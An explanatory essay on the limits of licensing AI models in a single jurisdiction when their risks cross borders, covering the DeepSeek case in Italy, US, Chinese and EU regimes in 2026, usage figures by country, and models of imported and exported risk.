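# The limits of licensing AI models in one jurisdiction when their risks cross borders

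## What a licence is and where a regulator's power ends

Governments require licences for many dangerous things, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, before anyone may sell or operate them. Since about 2023, some lawmakers and researchers have proposed licensing the most capable AI models too. They argue that the harm from such a model, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, could be too severe to leave to the courts afterwards. A licence rests on the law of one jurisdiction, which is a territory with its own law-making authority, such as a state or province, a country, or the European Union. AI models cross between jurisdictions as network traffic or as files, so residents may still use a model that their government has refused to license.

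On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), ordered two Chinese companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data. The companies ran DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch. When the Garante acted, the app was missing from Italian app stores but the website still worked, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The lawyer D'Ottavio described DeepSeek as open-source in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. Its developer had published the underlying models, so anyone in Italy could download one and run it offline, though nobody seems to have counted how many people did.

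The Garante was concerned about personal data going to China. It was not refusing a licence, because no Italian law required one. A copy running on a computer in Turin sends nothing to Hangzhou, so downloading the model arguably resolves that concern. But if a regulator refused to license a model because it was too good at breaking into computers, anyone with the hardware to run the model could get around the refusal by downloading it, because the capability is in the file.

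### Permission and its near relatives

A licence is permission that the law requires before anyone may train, release, offer or export a model, and that an authority can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. A law requires a licence if a developer would break it merely by releasing a harmless model without permission.

Several weaker arrangements resemble licensing, but none requires a developer to get approval before going ahead. Registration obliges the developer to tell an authority that a model exists. A disclosure duty obliges it to publish or report something, such as its safety plan or a serious accident. In a voluntary evaluation, a government tests the model with the developer's consent, and a bad result has no legal effect of its own. Supervision takes place after release, but it can look very much like licensing because a supervisor may be able to fine the developer or order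 the model off the market.

Proposals do not always distinguish licensing from registration. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) introduced licensing as a duty to register with a government body that would then require certain practices. That is a licence only if the body can also turn a developer away. Smith's more detailed suggestions do include this power, because a developer would have to show that its model behaves safely before deploying it.

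Any such law also needs a trigger, the event that brings a model under it. Smith divided the making of a frontier model (one at or near the state of the art) into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and noted that a law could require a licence for any of these. Microsoft might need a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence could also cover all three stages. The choice matters because some risks arise before deployment. If the law required a licence only for deployment, it would not yet apply to a model that thieves copied from a badly secured data centre during training.

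### Making rules and enforcing them

"Jurisdiction" can mean a territory, but it also means the legal power to make rules or to enforce them. International lawyers treat these as separate powers. The classic statement of the distinction is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The judgment left states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Lawyers have since narrowed the freedom to make rules, and usually look for some real connection between the conduct and the state, but the limit on exercising power abroad still stands.

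DeepSeek is an example of this gap. The companies behind it told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed. According to datenschutz notizen, it reasoned that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applied because people in Italy were using the web version. The GDPR expressly covers some foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so this was a fairly ordinary reading, and Italy had rules that bound the companies.

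Enforcing them was harder. Italian officials cannot search an office in Hangzhou or collect a fine from a Chinese bank account unless China helps. Without that help, they can act only on what is within reach, such as app stores that do business in Italy, internet providers that can block an address, and any assets the company keeps in Europe. This pressure can make a foreign chatbot inconvenient to use, and a company that wants European customers may well comply for that reason. But it does very little about a model file that people have already saved.

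### Where a model is, and who can stop it

Training an AI model produces a list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its servers and lets people use the model over a network. The provider can monitor what users ask for, block a person or a whole country, and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot later delete other people's copies. DeepSeek was available in both forms in January 2025, so an order to its Chinese operators could at most affect the hosted version.

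Four places matter legally in a model's life: where the developer trains it, where someone releases or hosts it, where people use it, and where the harm occurs. These can be in different countries. Suppose a company based in California trains a model in Norway and hosts it in Ireland, and a user in Brazil gets it to write malicious code that shuts down a hospital in Kenya. Norway could have stopped the training if it had known what to look for. Ireland could have the servers turned off, and Brazil could prosecute the user. The home authority (the regulator where the developer is based, here an American one) could give the company orders directly. A host authority (the regulator where people use the model) has to act through its control over access to the local market. Kenya, where the patients were harmed, has no direct power over any of the earlier steps unless Kenyans also use the model.

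If the model is open-weight, the Irish hosting step largely disappears, because the user in Brazil can host the model himself. The authorities with power over training and publication can then act only before the weights are released.

### The regimes of late 2026

China comes closest to a general licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, a category broad enough to include general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process. Officials examine the service before they accept the filing, and a provider cannot lawfully launch without that acceptance, so the filing is in effect a licence. The requirement applies only when a company offers a service to the public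 in mainland China. The Measures exempt developers who make no such offer, and they contain no express rule on publishing model weights. They also provide for technical measures, such as blocking, against services from abroad that break the rules.

The United States has taken almost the opposite approach, with substantial government involvement but no general legal requirement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had no permanent legal standing.

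The Trump administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review, but the order the President signed on 2 June was milder. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs officials to design a framework under which developers can offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), officials cannot use that part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

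Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September, and it remained so in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters more to other countries, since a regulator abroad might want to test a model in the same weeks as the US government. It did become public that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

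The main dispute is now over how voluntary all this is. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, bases its case on a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also described that month the odd combination of an order that disclaims any permit requirement and a release that the government had reportedly asked a company to stagger.

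The legal element of a licence is missing, because nobody has pointed to a law that obliged OpenAI to wait. The evidence that it feared punishment is circumstantial. Still, a company that has just watched officials take a competitor's models away from the public probably does not see a request as optional, and the Center seems right that the government's approval now carries weight. That influence does not extend abroad, because informal pressure works on companies that need something from Washington. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

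The administration moved further towards self-regulation on 29 September, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House appeared to have changed direction since June.

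The companies then agreed, on 3 December, to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses a deadline has broken a promise, but it can still lawfully release its models.

The only true licence among the American measures is the export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, in some cases, to give a foreign person access to it. Officials can refuse to grant it. The June order against Anthropic, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, falls under export control law. But that law applies because of foreign access, and it was not designed for judging whether a model is safe enough for Americans.

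The European Union supervises developers of general-purpose models without requiring them to get permission first, and California's Senate Bill 53 is a disclosure law.

| Regime | Trigger | Can an authority refuse in advance? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Offering a covered service to the public in mainland China | Yes, by not accepting the filing | A licence in effect, for services |
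| US, framework under the June order | The developer's decision to take part | Not under the order | Voluntary evaluation, with disputed pressure behind it |
| US, September accord | The company's signature | No | A promise of self-regulation |
| US, export controls | Export, or access by foreign persons, where controls apply | Yes | A licence, for crossing the border |
| EU, rules for general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | No | Supervision, with power to restrict or withdraw |
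| California, Senate Bill 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No | Disclosure and incident reporting |

### Countries that build no frontier models

Most governments, unlike those of China and the United States, have no frontier developers at home and face models trained elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules and plans such governments have written so far, including those of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. It covers primary texts up to 30 July 2026, whether in force, in draft or in strategy papers, and codes each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

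The paper identifies 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are binding, and two of those six require a model's developer to test it: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's framework act. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU as having such a duty, so the paper may not treat the Korean one as fully equivalent.) The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in statutes on online safety and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

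Prohibitions follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 that forbid a use of AI and 24 that forbid a capability. An authority can test for a capability before release but can detect a forbidden use only after it has happened, so most of these bans cannot screen models before release as a licence does. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best known of these bodies, tests the models that companies choose to submit.

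Even the EU and Korea, the two jurisdictions that regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and it adds two further conditions. A model whose training falls between the two thresholds is outside Korea's strictest class but inside the EU's, unless its developer rebuts the presumption.

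The study uses a deliberately chosen sample, so its percentages do not represent the world as a whole. It also leaves out defence and national security, where some of the firmest rules may be. Counting provisions measures how much a government has written, not how strong its rules are. Japanese ministries, for example, issue "guidance" that companies reportedly treat as orders.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to these states' position: each must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". That overstates the legal limit, because Kenya or Canada could legally require a licence for any model offered to its residents. China's filing rule already depends on where a model is offered, not where it was trained. China also has extensive control over its own network, so it can block a foreign service that does not apply. A government that lacks that control,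 or is unwilling to use it, can still pass the law, but it would depend on the foreign developer wanting access to the market enough to obey.

Some regulators have found a way round this by regulating the businesses that use AI instead of the developer. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI to the financial institutions it supervises. The guidance is not formally binding, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence to operate. This gives the central bank real power over how banks use AI, wherever the model came from, but none over a person using a downloaded copy at home.

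## Imported risk: why a local licence may not protect residents

The Emirati central bank has no power over a criminal in another country who uses a foreign model to attack an Emirati hospital. If cases like this account for most of the danger, a government could run an excellent licensing system and still leave its residents about as exposed as before.

A population's exposure is the harm it can expect from AI models, wherever they come from. In principle, one could estimate it by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its size and adding the results, although nobody can do this very precisely. Imported risk is the part of exposure that comes from models developed, released or approved outside the jurisdiction.

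The argument against relying on a local licence has three premises:

1. Most of a population's exposure comes from models that its licensing authority does not control.
2. A licence changes only the harm from models that the authority does control.
3. When the authority refuses a model, users and attackers can switch to one it does not control.

Therefore even a perfect licence would remove only a small part of residents' exposure.

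The first two premises are enough for this conclusion. An authority that controls the source of a fifth of the harm can remove at most a fifth of it, however well it does its job. The third premise makes the result worse, even for an authority that controls nearly everything, because the people it turns away may get what they want elsewhere.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, but a licence can have effects beyond the models it covers. A developer that wants access to a large market might make its model safer for everyone, which would give the authority more control than it appears to have. The other two premises depend on who makes models, who uses them and how easily those users switch models.

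### A formula for what a licence removes

Let s be the share of exposure that comes from models under the authority's control, e the fraction of that harm that the licence removes, and d the fraction of the removed harm that displacement brings back. Displacement happens when users switch from a refused model to one the authority does not control and cause the same harm with it. Multiplying s by e gives the harm that the licence removes at first, and multiplying by (1 − d) gives the part that stays removed:

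fall in exposure = s × e × (1 − d)

Suppose an authority controls a fifth of exposure (s = 0.2), its licence removes 80 percent of that share (e = 0.8), and half of what it removes comes back (d = 0.5). Total exposure then falls by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percent. If the authority controlled 90 percent of exposure instead, the fall would be 36 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

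| Case | s | e | d | Fall in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share under control | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Small share, perfect licence, no displacement | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Large share under control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Large share, most of the harm displaced | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% |

Neither e nor (1 − d) can exceed 1, so the fall cannot exceed s. Hiring better testers raises only e. In the first case, raising e from 0.8 to 1 would increase the fall from 8 percent to 10 percent.

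The share s depends on what a regulator can control, not on where a model comes from. A regulator that can block a foreign chatbot controls some imported risk, but it has no control over a domestic open-weight model that people have already downloaded. So subtracting imported risk from the total does not give s.

The quantity d is a fraction of harm, not the fraction of users who switch. Suppose a refusal cuts off 1,000 companies and 20 criminals, and the criminals would have caused nine-tenths of the harm. If every company goes without and every criminal finds an equally useful substitute, only 2 percent of users have switched, but d is 0.9. It could exceed 1, because a criminal who leaves a hosted model, where the provider might have noticed him, for an open-weight model that nobody monitors may do more damage than before. The refusal would then have increased exposure.

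### Who develops the models

AI development is heavily concentrated in two countries. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of the computing power for AI since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch calculated these shares in October 2026 from customs records and production data. The Chinese share is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total.

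The location of chips is also an imperfect guide to which models they run and whom those models serve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's computing capacity is not used by the leading developers. Chips in Texas may be serving a Brazilian company's customers or recommending videos.

A count of models is a more direct measure. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The chapter's PDF edition gives 50 and 30, with South Korea third at 5. Both versions use Epoch's database, and their figures probably differ because Epoch keeps adding models to it. Epoch chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as technical advance or high citation rates. As Stanford HAI notes, the result is not a census, and a model with authors in two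 countries can count for both. The count also gives a model used by a few laboratories the same weight as one used by millions of people.

Even some models that governments promote as their own are based on foreign ones. The National Law Review cites K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, and SEA-LION, from Singapore, both built on versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An Emirati regulator could require a licence for K2 Think, but it had no say in how Alibaba trained Qwen.

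### Whose models people use

Most of the published figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Separate news reports of its numbers are therefore a single piece of evidence.

In the week ending 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled about 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 53 percent of the total, and perhaps a good deal more, since some of the lower-ranked models that handled the remaining 80 trillion may also be Chinese. This majority is recent. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025)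 found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of weekly tokens on the same platform over the year to November 2025.

The Chinese lead depends on the measure used. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) counted requests instead of tokens for a week in October, and found 48 percent for Chinese models against 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Measuring spending changes the result much more. In August, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. People use cheap models for a vast amount of routine work and pay more for help with difficult tasks. Spending might therefore be the better guide to the risk of a sophisticated cyberattack, though an attacker who can manage with a cheap model will presumably use one.

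All of these counts exclude people who go directly to a developer, use a big cloud platform or open a consumer app, so they omit ChatGPT's ordinary users. Data from a second gateway, run by the software company Vercel, confirm part of the trend. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported that open-weight models went from 13 percent of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 to 56 percent in August, with only 14 percent of the spending. Those figures do not separate models by country.

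Download counts show a similar pattern but have different flaws. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. In February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives (modified versions that other developers publish) were based on Chinese models. Researchers also seem to prefer Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family.

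Download counts are a weak measure of use, however, because automated software fetches the same file repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, which are more precise than the public counts. Lambert and Brand also found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters (another word for weights) accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. Many of these are small enough to run on a good laptop, and they are probably not the models a licensing authority would worry about most.

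### What the figures imply for control

The first premise looks very strong for a government that has no major developer and licenses only local companies. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, had 0.6 percent of OpenRouter's volume over a year, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. If harm were proportional to token volume, a perfect licence covering only Mistral would reduce exposure by at most 0.6 percent. A licence required of any company offering a model to European customers would cover far more, because it would apply to American and Chinese services too.

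The United States has the largest developers, but it also imports models. By mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 58 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, roughly triple the share in January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

An American regulator would have some power over this traffic. Walker reported in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that providers headquartered in the United States serve 44 percent of the tokens on Chinese-built models. Walker is OpenRouter's head of insights, so he has good access to the data and a commercial interest in the subject. The regulator could order those providers to stop offering a particular model, but could do nothing about the Hangzhou laboratory that trained it. Customers might then send the same requests to a provider in Singapore.

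None of this measures harm, because people generate billions of tokens fixing spreadsheets, while a single conversation might help someone make a weapon. Models can also harm a population that rarely uses them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A hospital in a country with little AI use is still open to attack from anywhere. No public dataset seems to sort the harm from AI by the country that produced the model, so the first premise is plausible for most governments but unproven.

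### How easily people switch

Aubakirova and colleagues inferred "low switching friction" from the speed at which new models gained users. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from no traffic on OpenRouter to a substantial amount within a quarter. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service whose purpose is to make switching easy. A hospital that has spent a year connecting one model to its records would find it much harder. The study also found groups of early users who stayed with a model long after others had left, so even this restless population has its loyal members. (Its authors worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.)

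People who stop using one model may switch to another that the same regulator controls. TechCentral.ie reported that nine out of ten teams that had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it in August 2026, and that more of them moved to the same company's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. If a regulator refused to license one model and its users moved to another it had licensed, there would be no displacement, because the regulator would still control the model they were using.

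Those teams were saving money, and people whose government has refused a model may behave differently. None of these studies followed users after a ban. Substitutes do at least seem to be available. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese competition in March 2026. A small gap in a general score could still hide a large one in a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software.

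Attackers probably switch more readily than other users, because they have no compliance department and need only a model good enough for the job. If only the refused model can do the job, d starts near zero and rises when a competitor catches up. A refusal might then delay attackers by a few months, which could be quite valuable if people use the time to fix the systems at risk.

### When one approval exposes everyone

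The formula splits exposure into a part the authority controls and a part it doesn't. This split doesn't fit a dangerous open-weight model very well, because one release anywhere can expose every population at once.

Suppose ten authorities independently review the same dangerous model, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one approves it. If one country spends heavily on its authority and eliminates its mistakes, there is still a 37 percent chance that at least one of the other nine approves the model. The spending has lowered its residents' risk of a wrongful approval somewhere by three percentage points.

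Real authorities would not judge independently. If all ten relied on the same test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong approval somewhere would be 5 percent, the same as for a single authority. Most cases would fall between this and full independence. Suppose a flaw in a shared test makes all ten fail together 2.5 percent of the time, and independent mistakes bring each authority's total error rate to 5 percent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then about 25 percent.

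Correlation therefore helps when a single approval is enough to cause the harm. Its benefit is less clear for hosted models that each country admits separately. The ten authorities would make the same number of wrong approvals on average, but they would make them all at once, leaving no country that had kept the model out and could warn the others.

The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the general problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose each member of a group can take a step that affects all of them, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Even if everyone cares only about the common good, the group will act more often than it should, because the member who most underestimates the harm effectively decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared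 this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should be more willing to go along with the group's judgement.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. The objection has some force for AI, because having more authorities also makes it less likely that all of them will refuse a harmless model. If ten authorities each independently had a 50 percent chance of wrongly refusing one, they would all refuse it only about once in a thousand times, which might please someone who thinks regulators are mostly too cautious. But a government can reverse a wrong refusal the next year, while nobody can recall published weights, so the curse matters most where the possible harm is very large.

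The 40 percent figure also applies only if a developer needs somebody's approval. In most countries, developers can publish model weights without it, and a developer refused approval in one country might move to one of these, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Whether the model is released then depends on the developer's own judgement, even if nine authorities elsewhere are strict.

### Harms that a local authority can still reduce

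Ordinary businesses mostly obey the law where they operate, because they have assets that a court can seize and contracts they want to keep. The National Law Review advises companies choosing a model that the legal restrictions may matter as much as its capabilities. A lawyer's advice doesn't prove that anyone follows it, but it would be surprising if large companies ignored the question. The American firms that send most of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models are, as far as anyone knows, doing so legally. If their government prohibited one of those models, most would presumably stop using it. Local authorities can therefore have considerable control even where businesses use foreign models heavily.

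Some harms also require someone to deploy the model locally. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Bad advice from a medical system is a malfunction, and it harms patients in the hospital that installed the system. The health regulator can refuse to allow that use wherever the model came from, and the hospital is unlikely to run a banned system in secret. With s at 0.9, e at 0.8 and d at only 0.05, exposure to such harm would fall by 68 percent.

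This is a good reply to the claim that a local licence is useless, but it works less well for malicious use, where the person running the model may be a criminal in another country who would not apply for a licence. The strongest case for licensing frontier models is to prevent such use, so a licence may be most effective against harms that concern its advocates less.

Another way to protect people from foreign attackers is to make the attacks fail. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, lists several groups that can do this, including banks that block suspicious payments, security firms that fix software flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. If a hospital patches a flaw in its software, an attack through that flaw fails whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at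 all. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping, so someone who has obtained a recipe for a pathogen from a model may still be unable to get the material.

Such defences are not limited by the ceiling s because they apply to all models. Suppose they prevent 10 percent of the harm from every source, which is more than the 8 percent prevented by the first licence in the table. If the country has both, and the licence works equally well on the harm that remains, exposure falls by 1 − (0.90 × 0.92), or about 17 percent. A government that controls only a small share of its exposure may well get more from spending its next million dollars on defences than on licensing.

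AI Frontiers went further in August 2025, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default, partly because the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. They also reported more evidence of attackers using AI in real cyber operations. Defences are still needed, if anything more urgently, but the case for relying on them alone now looks weaker.

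The commentary gives no figures for how much harm these measures prevent. Patching protects only the organisations that do it, and some hospital equipment runs on software that its manufacturer stopped updating years ago. Defenders may also need a capable model to find the flaws first, so refusing to license one could leave local security teams worse equipped than attackers. A customer who fails one DNA supplier's screening can try a company in a country that does not require screening.

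## Exported risk: why a licensing authority may ignore harm abroad

That country's government may have little reason to require screening, because its DNA companies would pay for the checks while most of the people protected would live elsewhere. An authority that licenses AI models is in a similar position. Its approvals can create exported risk, which is expected harm to people outside a jurisdiction from models approved or released inside it.

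Economists call harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in it an externality. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) applies the usual example, factory smoke that drifts over a border, to American states. The state with the factories gets the jobs and tax revenue but suffers only part of the damage, so it allows too much smoke. A successful AI developer likewise brings its home country jobs, taxes and prestige, while misuse of its model can harm people anywhere, including foreigners who cannot vote against the officials who approved the model.

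### Two decisions in numbers

Suppose an authority approves a model whenever the benefit to its own residents exceeds the harm to them. In arbitrary units, one model brings residents a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, and causes a harm of 20 abroad. The authority approves it because residents have a net gain of 6, even though the world as a whole has a net loss of 14.

Another model would bring a benefit of 2 and a harm of 4 at home, so the authority refuses it. The model would have brought a net benefit of 15 abroad, perhaps because it is good at diagnosing a disease that is rare in the developer's country. The refusal deprives the world of a net benefit of 13.

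| Model | Home benefit | Home harm | Net effect abroad | Decision | Effect of approval on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm mostly abroad | 10 | 4 | −20 | Approve | −14 |
| Benefit mostly abroad | 2 | 4 | +15 | Refuse | +13 |

Ignoring foreigners can therefore make an authority too strict as well as too lax. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, was strict, and much of its burden fell abroad.

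The authority would decide both cases correctly even if it cared only a third as much about foreigners as about residents. Let w be the weight it gives to an effect abroad, compared with the same effect at home. It refuses the harmful model if 6 − 20w is below zero, so w must be above 0.3. It approves the beneficial one if −2 + 15w is above zero, so w must be above about 0.13. International law gives states some duties towards each other, but it sets no such weight, and domestic voters may not reward an authority for adopting one.

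Badly chosen licence conditions could increase exported risk. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US government limited how much pollution the air in each place could contain. A state could meet the limit by letting factories build taller chimneys, which sent the pollution to the next state. According to Revesz, the country had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. If an AI authority judged a developer only by incidents at home, the developer could test a risky feature on foreign users first, or monitor only domestic users for misuse. To prevent this, the authority would have to apply its conditions to the model's users everywhere.

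### Whether a large state bears enough of the harm

The United States and China are so large that they would suffer much of the harm from their own models. Perhaps they would license those models sensibly out of self-interest.

Let b be the home country's share of a model's worldwide benefit and h its share of the worldwide harm. A self-interested authority approves the model if b × benefit is greater than h × harm, so it tolerates worldwide harm of up to b/h times the benefit. For the world as a whole, the harm should not exceed the benefit. The authority will meet that standard in every case only if b equals h, whatever the country's size.

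If a large state receives half of the benefit and a quarter of the harm, b/h is 2, and the state will approve models that do up to twice as much harm as good. A small state with one very successful developer might receive 10 percent of the benefit and 0.2 percent of the harm, which would make its ratio 50. Size reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its economic output, so its share of the harm would depend heavily on whether a model endangered lives or money.

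The argument from self-interest works better for catastrophes. Suppose the large state is considering a model with a worldwide benefit of 20 and a small chance of causing a disaster with a worldwide harm of 4,000. With the same shares as before, the state would gain 10 from the model and lose 1,000 in the disaster, so it refuses a license if the probability of disaster is above 1 percent. If the authority counted benefits and harms worldwide, it would refuse above 0.5 percent. It therefore wrongly approves the model only when the probability is between those figures, assuming it can estimate the probability.

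Rivalry between large states makes this less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not doing the same. Some of the benefit a government counts may be a loss to someone else. If 5 of the 10 units of home benefit come from overtaking a rival, and the rival loses 5, the world gains only 5.

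American policy in 2026 hints that a large population is not enough to make a government license AI models. The United States had some 340 million people to protect, but the Trump administration did not require a licence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that by September talk of existential risk had become mainstream, but President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown. He may believe that the risks are small, or that falling behind China would be worse, so his resistance is little evidence of how much he values foreigners.

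### Competition for developers

An authority might also be lenient about risks to its own residents because it fears losing developers. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to another jurisdiction to escape stricter rules, usually in the hope of still serving customers in the old one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that this is cheaper for digital services than for businesses with large physical assets. In their example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and offered the service to readers in Europe. EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning done in America.

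If a licence were required to train an AI model, a developer could avoid the requirement by moving its data centre abroad. If a licence were instead required to offer the model to residents, the developer would have to comply or give up the market, wherever it trained the model.

Fear of such moves leads to the race-to-the-bottom argument. As the legal scholar Swire described it, states lower their environmental standards below the best level to attract industry. If one relaxes its rules, its neighbours have to follow or lose factories, and all end up with dirtier air than their residents wanted.

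Revesz, answering Swire and other critics, thought this was a poor general argument for national minimum standards. A state that competes for a factory is in effect selling the right to locate there. Competition between sellers is normally good, and he saw no reason why this market should be different. He relied partly on a model by the economists Oates and Schwab, in which jurisdictions compete for investment by choosing taxes and environmental standards. In the model, each jurisdiction tightens its standard until the value residents place on slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would lose by getting it, which is efficient for society as a whole.

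Revesz accepted that competition could produce lax standards under other assumptions, since a company with market power might extract a concession from a state. But he thought it could as easily produce standards that were too strict, because a state with market power might demand too much from companies. He added that if environmental rules were national, states would still compete through taxes or other regulation, and the damage would appear there.

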